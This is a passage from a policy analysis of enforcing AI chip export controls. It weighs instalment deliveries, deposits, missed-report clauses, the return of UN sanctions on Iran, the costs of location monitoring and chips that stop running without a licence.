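| 3 | 15,000 | 5,000 | $1,350 million | $300 million | +$1,050 million |
| 4 | 20,000 | 0 | $1,800 million | $0 | +$1,800 million |

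Cheating would cost the operator a net $450 million after one delivery but gain it a net $300 million after two. Its best plan is to pass every check until the fourth and final delivery arrives, then move all 20,000 chips, because the supplier will have nothing left to withhold. The threat to withhold deliveries lasts beyond that point only if the operator hopes to place another order.

Substitutes weaken the threat from the start. If the operator could replace each withheld chip with a rival product that earned it $40,000, it would lose only $20,000 per chip. Diverting the first delivery would then cost it $300 million in profit and bring in $450 million. For now, good substitutes are hard to make. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three companies produce the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes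 the machines that print the finest circuits.

Instalments make honest operators wait for their chips. If a chip earns $20,000 a year, this schedule postpones $300 million of income, and a customer that needs all 20,000 chips for one training run can't start for 18 months.

Location checks would miss the takeover in version B, so the supplier could also require what IAPS calls a compute provisioning audit, in which an auditor examines how much capacity the data centre has given to each customer. If the host state turns the auditor away, the operator hasn't passed, and the supplier would withhold the next delivery even without knowing who is using the chips.

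### Deposits and spare parts

A deposit can preserve some of the threat of a penalty after the last delivery. Before the first chips ship, the operator places money with a bank outside the host state, and it loses that money if it breaks the contract. Construction companies already use a similar instrument, the demand guarantee, under which a bank pays when it receives specified documents, without investigating the underlying dispute. For chips, the documents could be a log of the failed checks and an arbitrator's ruling.

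The deposit would have to exceed $300 million to make diversion unprofitable after the second delivery, and $1.8 billion after the fourth. The chips themselves cost only $600 million at an assumed $30,000 each, and few honest operators would deposit three times that. A more realistic deposit of $120 million would offset the gain from diverting about 1,300 chips.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) lists escrow, in which a third party holds assets as security for a promise, among its more speculative ideas. The paper discusses how the United States might reassure rivals that it won't misuse powerful AI, but one concern it raises applies here too. If AI makes its owners much richer, a sum that seems large when the parties sign may seem trivial when one of them is deciding whether to cheat.

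The supplier shouldn't receive a forfeited deposit, because it would then profit from declaring a breach. The supplier may also never claim the money, to avoid losing a valued customer. The contract could instead let the Commerce Department claim the deposit and pay it into a neutral fund.

Withdrawing support needs no deposit, but it is a weaker measure. If 5% of the chips failed each year and nobody could replace them, the buyer in Shenzhen would still have about 8,600 of its 10,000 chips after three years and would have lost only about $65 million of the $0.9 billion. Making chips stop working without a valid licence, as in Representative Foster's planned bill, would be much stronger. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a similar design.

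### When a missed report is a breach

A missed-report clause makes the operator responsible for sending the promised reports. If they don't arrive, the supplier can establish a violation without having to show that the chips have left the building.

A longer deadline can prevent many false alarms. Suppose 200 data centres have signed such a clause and all are honest. If each has a 1 in 200 chance of a complete outage on any given day, a one-day deadline would wrongly put about one of them in breach every day. If each has a 1 in 5,000 chance per month of an outage lasting 30 days, a 30-day deadline would do so only once or twice in three years. A violator with 10,000 chips would earn $25 million during those 30 days, which seems acceptable given how many false alarms the longer deadline would prevent.

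An honest operator whose network is down needs another way to show that it still has its chips. IAPS suggests random return requests, which require the customer to send back particular chips at short notice. It rates the method as highly effective, though nobody yet uses it for export controls. Suppose an arbitrator picks 20 serial numbers at random and gives the operator a week to ship those chips. If half of the operator's 20,000 chips had gone to Shenzhen, the chance that all 20 were still in Kuala Lumpur would be about one in a million. The test is weaker against small diversions, since an operator that had moved 5% of its chips would pass 36% of the time. A smuggler might also bring the requested chips back in time if the deadline were too long.

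The host state can block this appeal by banning the return of chips, just as it can block the reports. In such cases, the contract could keep deliveries suspended, because the supplier still wouldn't know where its chips were. The operator would get its deposit back unless an arbitrator found that it had helped cause the obstruction. A government could exploit this exception to protect a guilty operator, so treating innocent operators fairly weakens deterrence somewhat.

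Resale creates another gap. According to IAPS, American law doesn't hold chip designers and server makers responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on, unless those companies knew that the reseller intended to divert them. A missed-report clause in Nvidia's contract with a distributor therefore does little unless the distributor and every later reseller must include the same clause in their own contracts, down to the data centre.

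### Binding the supplier

The supplier may be the first to want to avoid withholding chips, since withholding 10,000 would cost it $300 million in sales. It will be tempted to believe a good customer with a plausible excuse. Commerce could remove that temptation by issuing a separate export licence for each delivery, so that shipping without a passed check would be illegal.

Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes a related rule, under which companies in countries such as Malaysia could import up to 1,700 H100-class chips a year without a licence if the chips had approved safeguards, such as location checks repeated every month or so, but only 200 without them. Commerce could revoke its approval of a chip model if the safeguards proved inadequate. The scheme would give manufacturers a good reason to build the checks. However, officials would decide whether to revoke approval,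 and they would be responding to a weak design rather than a particular customer's conduct. Burga also advises against using the scheme to sell to China or Russia, whose governments might defeat the safeguards.

Governments back out of commitments too. Burga's proposal was written for export rules that the Biden administration had issued in January 2025, but the Trump administration abandoned those rules that May. Patell and Guest use the term "type shift problem" for the risk that a government can make a sincere promise and later change leaders or decide differently.

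A coalition can make it harder for any one member to back down. The Chemical Weapons Convention, as Roberts notes, prohibits sales of certain chemicals to countries that stay outside it, so members don't have to agree on a new penalty for each outsider. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), similarly sets a presumption of denial for AI chip sales to non-members. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would restrict large exports of advanced chips to any state that an international agency had not found compliant. Under that rule, a host that refused inspectors would not be found compliant and so would get few chips. But a coalition can break up, and Scher and Thiergart think it is difficult to design shared export controls that would hold if a member later decided to break the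 agreement.

### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran contained the best-known penalty of this kind. It lifted UN sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme and closer monitoring, and Security Council Resolution 2231 set out a procedure, known as "snapback", for restoring the sanctions. Any participant could notify the Council of "significant non-performance", which started a 30-day period, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*. The sanctions then returned unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Russia and China couldn't use their own vetoes to stop the sanctions from returning, as they could have to block new ones.

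Somebody still had to start the procedure. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later began to exceed its limits. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the extra monitoring, and in June 2022 it removed 27 of the International Atomic Energy Agency's cameras. Inspectors lost their continuous record of how many centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, Iran was making. The loss of monitoring triggered no automatic penalty. Britain, France and Germany spent years trying diplomacy and started the procedure only in August 2025, less than two months before their right to do so expired. A missed-report clause with a fixed deadline would have taken effect much sooner.

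By then the agency had withdrawn its inspectors for safety after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June, and Iran's president had signed a law suspending cooperation, according to an agency report whose text the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian.

The procedure worked as its drafters intended. On 19 September, only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to keep the sanctions lifted, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed by nine votes to four, as Massoud (2025) reported in *UN Security Council blocks bid to delay Iran 'snapback' sanctions*. The sanctions returned the next day. They freeze Iranian assets abroad, halt arms deals and penalise missile development, according to NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran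 Sanctions Monitoring* (2026).

Russia and China don't accept that any of this happened lawfully. Russia's ambassador said that the three European countries had skipped the agreement's procedure for settling disputes, according to UN News (2025). Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reports that Russia also argues that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and that this took the issue off the Council's agenda.

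Russia and China have since blocked the steps that did need a new decision. The sanctions committee had not met by September 2026, a year after its revival, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*. The two countries rejected eight candidates for its panel of experts, and on 17 September they vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). The agency's board had referred Iran to the Council earlier that month. NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access* reports that observers saw the referral as largely symbolic because Russia and China could veto any new sanctions.

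Snapback therefore restored the sanctions over the objections of two permanent members, which an ordinary vote could not have done. Britain maintains that the sanctions bind every UN member, but each government has to freeze the accounts and stop the cargoes itself, and two of the most powerful say there is nothing to enforce. One possible substitute for the UN panel is a monitoring team run by France, Germany, Britain and the United States, like the one that followed the end of UN monitoring in North Korea. Supplying chips in instalments depends on fewer people than UN sanctions, which work only if many governments act, because withholding a delivery mainly requires one supplier not to ship.

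### When a penalty makes things worse

Before the sanctions returned, China's delegate warned the Council that Iran was threatening countermeasures, according to a United Nations summary of the meeting. Iran had agreed in Cairo on 9 September to terms for resuming inspections. It moved to suspend that deal after the sanctions returned, and declared the deal over on 20 November 2025, the day the agency's board demanded regular reports on Iran's uranium.

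In October 2026 inspectors had access only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant (News, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access*, 2026). The IAEA said in its November report that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared nuclear material, which includes about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Six days later the United States and the three European countries accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). The bombing and the new war that began in February 2026 may explain more of Iran's resistance to inspections than the sanctions do. Still, snapback did not bring the inspectors back, and once the Europeans had used it, they could no longer offer to withhold it.

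A chip supplier could similarly lose its monitoring if it stopped both deliveries and support, because the Malaysian government might then order every data centre in the country, including compliant ones, to stop reporting. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes the same danger between states. If an agreement relies only on verification, other members may respond to a violation by ceasing to verify and comply themselves, which leaves everyone less safe.

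Automatic rules on both sides could turn an accident into a dispute. Suppose Malaysian law cut off reports to any supplier that suspended a delivery. A ship damages a cable, and the chips in Kuala Lumpur send no reports for 30 days. The supplier suspends the next delivery, and Malaysia cuts off the reports in response. The operator then cannot resume reporting even after the cable is repaired, and it may lose its deposit although nobody has moved any chips.

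A supplier can lower this risk by making only the reversible steps automatic. It can postpone a delivery on the 30th day and release it if the chips reply on the 40th. Forfeiting a deposit or making a public accusation is much harder to undo, so those steps should wait for an arbitrator. However, a guilty operator can use that wait to lobby for an exception.

The contract should also specify in advance how the penalty ends. Resolution 2231 made the UN sanctions easy to restore, but lifting them again would take a new resolution that the United States could veto, so Iran can't be sure of relief even if it reopens its sites. A supplier could instead promise to resume deliveries once the missing chips had reported from Kuala Lumpur for 30 days. A year after the diversion in the instalment example, the 10,000 chips in Shenzhen can still earn $600 million, the same as the lawful profit on the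 10,000 chips the supplier is withholding. From then on, the operator would gain by bringing the diverted chips back, if the buyer would give them up.

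## Does detection alone add enough to justify its costs?

A supplier that stops a delivery because chips have gone silent needs a monitoring system, and somebody has to pay for it. A sceptic could accept that signed reports are good evidence and still think the money wasted. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Governments would learn of any large violation anyway.
2. They often do nothing about the violations they know of.
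3. The violator keeps the chips and most of what they earn.
4. Monitoring costs money, trust and sales.

A simple formula connects these claims:

*added value = chance that a report changes a decision × benefit of the better decision − cost of the system*

Even a perfect report is worth nothing if it has no chance of changing a decision, either because the US Commerce Department would have stopped the next shipment to Kuala Lumpur anyway or because it would never have stopped it. If the violator already has all the chips it needs, the benefit is small. A report can also make a decision worse, as when a broken switch is mistaken for a violation and an honest operator loses its delivery, so mistakes count as negative benefits.

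### Would governments find out anyway?

It is already public knowledge that AI chips are smuggled. Vendors at a market in Shenzhen openly sell H100 chips, according to a New York Times report cited by Transformer. Representative Foster told Reuters in 2025 that there were already credible reports of smuggling, some of them not public. American investigators also built their best-known cases without any data reported by chips.

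Research on treaties also partly supports the sceptic. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology, although some agreements would need major investment in new equipment. But states that sign an agreement have accepted some checking, unlike an uncooperative host.

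The best reply to the sceptic is that officials can know chips are being smuggled without knowing which buyer to stop supplying. The Center for AI Safety cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips worth $5–7 billion to China in 2024. CSIS reports estimates that more than a million of Nvidia's deliberately weakened chips have reached China through grey markets since October 2022. These figures cover different chips and periods, so they may both be right, but neither would help an official decide whether to license exports to a particular buyer in Kuala Lumpur.

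Nvidia's account of chip diversion has changed. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". By October 2026 the company was saying that authorities and the press had found only an insignificant amount compared with the capacity China already has, according to Infobae. On 3 December Huang told senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

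The October statement is weak evidence that smuggling is rare, because it covers only the diversion that somebody found. If hardly anyone can trace a chip after its sale, the known total will be small whether smuggling is rare or common. The comparison with China's existing capacity is a better argument. If diverted chips added very little to that capacity, catching them would bring little benefit. But chips worth $5–7 billion in a single year are hard to call insignificant.

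Other ways of finding hidden chips also have gaps. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews 20 hardware mechanisms and notes that electricity records and infrared images can reveal a large cluster. But power use alone doesn't show whether the cluster is training AI or running a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often these methods raise false alarms. Software that classifies workloads has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but only in data centres that cooperate, and nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work.

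The claim that governments would find out anyway is therefore fairly strong when 10,000 chips are in one new building, but weak when they are split among four warehouses. Even with the large building, governments might find out late. The Super Micro charges came ten months after the largest shipments prosecutors describe, and a supplier that delivers every six months would have sent at least one more batch by then.

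### When officials would rather not act

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked at the December hearing how Huang had come to put national security at risk "and why our government let him do that", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Her question is fair, given how long Commerce took to blacklist Megaspeed.

Some inaction comes from a shortage of staff, and reports can help by showing investigators where to look first. CSIS would rather address the shortage with more investigators, more overseas inspections, and enforcement officers stationed with governments in places such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates. Monitoring would take little money from these measures, because chipmakers would pay for most of it, while Congress pays for the investigators. But CSIS is right that a lead is useless if nobody has time to follow it.

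Unwillingness is harder to overcome. An official who has decided not to offend a large company or a friendly government usually knows the facts already, and another 10,000 signatures won't change that decision.

A report might still make inaction more embarrassing. After questioning Huang in private, Representative Brian Mast accused him of "a willful blindness" and complained that his most frequent answers were "I do not recall" and "I don't know". A dated log of missed reports, with a copy at Commerce, would make such answers harder for both Huang and officials to give.

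The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act: A Bipartisan Solution to Chip Smuggling* (2025) recommends a separate bill that would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the fines the government collects. An employee who knew that a seller was ignoring missed reports would then have a reason to come forward. But the reward depends on a fine, so it does little where the government is unwilling to impose one.

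Megaspeed is also a counterexample to the sceptic's view. Huang told senators that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, put the company on the no-sale list after somebody blocked some inspections of shipments, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia says it still has no proof that Megaspeed smuggled anything. The blocked inspections were enough to change a decision worth a great deal of money, long before Commerce acted. Chip reports would have improved on this only if they had given an earlier warning or shown where the chips were.

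Nvidia hasn't promised to respond the same way next time. It has disclosed no penalties for foreign cloud providers that don't comply with its new tracking requirement, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

The third premise, that the violator keeps the benefit, is true of the chips it already has, but detection helps mostly by improving decisions about chips that haven't shipped yet. That help comes too late if one batch is enough to do the damage. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) warns that penalties after the fact may not be viable if an AI catastrophe would make any enforcement pointless. If 10,000 chips already delivered could cause such a catastrophe, stopping the next 5,000 would offer little protection. But this is a stronger argument for chips that can't run without permission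 than for leaving chips unmonitored.

### What a report is worth in three cases

Suppose 10,000 chips have gone from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen and the next delivery is 5,000 chips. Keeping those 5,000 from the violator would be worth $200 million to the US government. The only decision is whether to stop the delivery. The probabilities in the table are assumptions.

| Case | Chance of stopping without the report | Chance with the report | Value of the report |
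|---|---|---|---|
| Visible: one large building, found by satellite | 60% | 65% | $10 million |
| Hidden: four ordinary warehouses | 5% | 55% | $100 million |
| Ignored: officials know and prefer not to act | 10% | 12% | $4 million |

If the monitoring system costs $40 million over three years, detecting one hidden diversion would justify the cost. It would take four visible diversions or ten ignored ones to justify the same amount. In version B, the location reports would have no value because they wouldn't change anyone's mind.

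Nobody knows in advance which kinds of violation will occur, so a government has to judge the system by its value across a mix of them. If one hidden, two visible and two ignored diversions occurred in three years, the reports would be worth $128 million, or $88 million after subtracting the cost of the system.

If Nvidia makes a profit of $15,000 on each chip, losing sales of fewer than 6,000 chips to buyers who dislike monitoring would cancel that surplus. The Kuala Lumpur data centre alone ordered 20,000. Nvidia's profit and US security are different kinds of value, but Congress has to weigh them against each other. Whether customers leave affects the result much more than reasonable changes to the price of the timing servers.

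### Money and security

The $40 million is close to the top of the published range. IAPS estimates that a software-only location check would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSIS gives a similar figure for the firmware update alone and adds $2.5–12.5 million a year for a worldwide network of 100 to 500 timing servers. The update and three years of the network would cost about $8.5–38.5 million. Even at the high estimate, the network would cost $125 a year for each of the 100,000 processors that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already covers.

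CSIS also lists costs such as audits, legal work and procedures for investigating alarms, but gives no figures for them. These costs could easily exceed the cost of the servers, especially if chips often stop responding for innocent reasons. CSIS notes that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once.

A mandate that required new hardware would be far more expensive. Designing a leading AI processor already costs more than $500 million, although that figure covers the whole processor and isn't an estimate for adding a location check. CSIS says major design changes typically take two to three years to go from concept through validation, which helps explain why a six-month deadline alarmed chipmakers.

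In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2026) said it could not support "blanket mandates" for unproven mechanisms on chips. Supporters answer that the technology works. The Foundation for American Innovation says a small team of generalist software engineers built a working location check for an H100 in a few weeks. The Center for AI Safety quotes Nvidia's statement that software-based checks are "technically feasible to develop", and complains that opponents resist deployment and then cite the lack of deployment as a reason to doubt the technology.

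The SIA's objection about testing has some merit, because a prototype on one chip doesn't show how often a system covering a million chips would raise false alarms. But Nvidia, the SIA's most important member, has since weakened that objection. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told senators that Nvidia had deployed Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling", but added that no company could stop smuggling alone. If Nvidia can contractually require foreign cloud providers to use the software, it's difficult to argue that similar software is infeasible when Congress requires it.

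Critics cited by CSIS raise a separate objection about security, arguing that chips that contact an outside server give attackers another way in for spying or sabotage. The Center for AI Safety replies that location software would use the channels that already carry attestations, could not read a customer's data, and would run separately from the customer's workloads, much as temperature monitoring does.

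This is a good answer to the objection that monitoring spies on computations, but a weaker one to the objection that it adds risk, because any software that accepts messages from the internet can contain mistakes. A central record of where the world's advanced chips are would also interest thieves and foreign intelligence services. The bill lets sites that need complete isolation accept audits instead of connecting, but they then lose the cheap, frequent checks that make monitoring attractive.

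Much of Nvidia's public case concerns kill switches rather than detection. Its 2025 blog post compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. That's a reasonable objection to a chip that an outsider can disable, but a chip that only reports its location is more like a car with a number plate.

### Will buyers go elsewhere?

The SIA also warns that rushed requirements risk "undermining global trust in American semiconductor technologies". DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have valid commercial reasons to verify locations, but argues that a government mandate would give the impression that American control over AI technology is deepening.

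CSIS draws a parallel with the F-35 fighter. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have dropped or reconsidered purchases, partly over fears that Washington controls the aircraft through embedded software. CSIS expects chipmakers in Europe and Israel to present themselves as neutral alternatives. It also notes that Beijing has already used export controls to justify investment in the Chinese chipmakers Biren and Moore Threads.

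The fighter is an imperfect comparison. Rising costs also influenced those governments, and the fear that an aircraft might stop working is more like the fear of a kill switch than a dislike of location reports. An air force can also choose among several fighters, while a company that wants tens of thousands of the best AI chips has few suppliers. Even the Center for AI Safety, which worries about buyers turning to China, says China currently lacks the capacity to meet world demand.

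Supporters claim that monitoring would raise sales. NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that six companies told congressional leaders in June 2026 that monitoring would bring faster export approvals, larger transactions and access to new markets. These gains depend on Washington relaxing its regional restrictions in return. If it requires monitoring but keeps the restrictions, customers will bear the burden without them.

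Neither side has sales data to support its forecast. Nvidia's revenue from China won't show which forecast is right, because other policies affect it heavily. Eastland reports that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October, and that it has since stopped selling the licensed H200. The new requirement for foreign cloud providers is a better test. If many of them switch to other suppliers in 2027 and name tracking as the reason, the objection will look much stronger.

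Detection alone still adds too little to justify its costs in some cases. More reports add little when officials already know about a violation and don't intend to act. Location checks are poor value if the main worry is takeovers like version B. A costly redesign of the chip just to improve its reports would be hard to justify as long as software catches most of the same diversions.

Detection has some value even without enforcement, because stopping a future delivery requires no cooperation from the host. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary that the Heritage Foundation republished, adds that even imperfect checks make smuggling harder and more expensive. The Office of Senator Tom Cotton likewise concedes in a March 2026 letter that "no tool is foolproof". Software that costs a few million dollars a year shouldn't have to meet a very high standard to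 justify its cost. The best remaining objection, that detection would lose customers, is still a guess.

### Chips that stop without a licence

A chip could also enforce a rule itself. Under *offline licensing*, it runs only while it holds a valid licence, a small file signed by an outside issuer. Each licence permits a fixed amount of computation. When the chip has used up that amount, it stops or slows down drastically.

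To renew the licence, the chip produces a random number, which the operator sends to the issuer with the chip's identity. If the issuer approves, it signs a new licence for that chip and that number, so the licence works only on that chip and only once. The chip checks the signature with a public key that the manufacturer built into it. The operator can carry the request and the licence on a memory stick, so the scheme works offline.

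*Can Hardware Save Us from Software*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, sums up the appeal of such mechanisms: "If you control AI hardware, you control AI." But the host controls the building where the hardware is. Licensing gets around this by making the chips stop unless outsiders issue licences. A host that blocks licences therefore shuts down the chips, whereas blocking reports would leave them running.

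| Event | Reporting only | Renewable licence |
|---|---|---|
| Host cuts off all contact | Chips run, and outsiders see only silence | Chips stop when the allowance is used up |
| Outside server fails for weeks | False alarms | Honest customers' chips may stop |
| Operator defeats the chip's security | Outsiders receive false reports | Chips run for as long as they last |
| Washington misuses its position | It can make a false accusation | It can shut down a lawful data centre |

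Suppose each licence covers 30 days of full use. In version A, the buyer in Shenzhen would gain about $25 million before the 10,000 chips stopped, compared with $0.9 billion over three years. Few people would pay a smuggler much for chips that last a month. In version B, before each renewal, the issuer could demand evidence of who was using the chips. If the Malaysian government forbade the operator to provide it, the issuer could decline to sign the next licence.

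Licensing still depends on detection, because the issuer has to know whom to refuse. The smuggler could send the random numbers from Shenzhen to an accomplice in Kuala Lumpur, who would submit them as if the chips were still there. To prevent this, the issuer would have to require a location check with each renewal. A location check based on timing needs a live connection, so the memory stick would no longer be enough. A site that wants to stay offline would have to admit an inspector instead.

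### What could go wrong with licensing

The worst accidental failure would affect honest customers all at once. If a lawful chip earns $20,000 a year, a ten-day stoppage at a 20,000-chip data centre costs about $11 million. A failure in the issuer's own system that stopped 200 such data centres would cost about $2.2 billion. Licences lasting 90 days would give the issuer more time to recover, but a smuggler would gain up to $75 million before the chips stopped.

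Buyers may worry more about deliberate misuse. An American official in a trade dispute could threaten to let a country's licences expire, even if every operator there had obeyed the rules. Requiring several governments to sign licences would make this harder, though any of them could then block an honest customer's renewal.

A host would gain more by breaking the lock than by faking a report. Ansari compares three ways to build the meter. The cheapest would adapt the performance counters already on Nvidia's H100. Nvidia designed these counters for finding faults, and firmware can access them. Ansari considers this option the weakest against a determined adversary.

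The second design spreads about 10,000 small locks across the chip, each controlling a piece of essential circuitry, so an attacker would have to defeat a great many of them. Each lock would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up less than 1% of an H100, but no single protective barrier would surround them. The third design, the flexHEG enclosure, is easier to protect, but a single successful attack defeats the whole system. Stealing the issuer's signing key could be even worse, since the thief might be able to license every chip.

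Ansari argues that designers should make tampering detectable, as nuclear inspectors do with their seals, rather than try to build chips that nobody can break. This is sensible where inspectors can visit. An uncooperative host won't let them in, so the chip itself has to respond to tampering.

The flexHEG memo takes that requirement far enough to suggest destroying a tampered chip with nanothermite, which burns at extremely high temperatures. In one version, electricity holds the charge back, so an attacker who cuts the power sets it off instead of disabling it. Batteries would have to keep the charge from going off during shipping and power cuts. Data-centre managers and their insurers would probably object to this.

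Licensing would also arrive too late for the chips in Kuala Lumpur. A firmware version could use security hardware that chips already have, but it would be more exposed to sophisticated physical attacks. The memo expressed hope that enough coordinated research could produce convincing prototypes of the stronger design by the end of 2025. In April 2026, Ansari still classed on-chip meters as plausible but lacking working prototypes, and cited an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment. If serious work began in 2027, wide deployment would come between 2032 and 2035. Ansari warns that the concentration of chipmaking in a few companies, which makes such rules possible, may not last much longer than that.

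Buyers could reject licensed chips long before then, and the prospect of licensing may also make them suspicious of chips that only report their location. Supporters of the Chip Security Act promise that it requires no kill switch, but Foster, one of its sponsors, already plans a licensing bill. Chinese regulators also raised concerns about remote shutdown during the H20 dispute. A customer in Malaysia might reasonably ask whether an update could let the software that reports a chip's location also stop the chip. Nvidia could promise in the sales contract not to add that function, but American law could later require it to break the promise.
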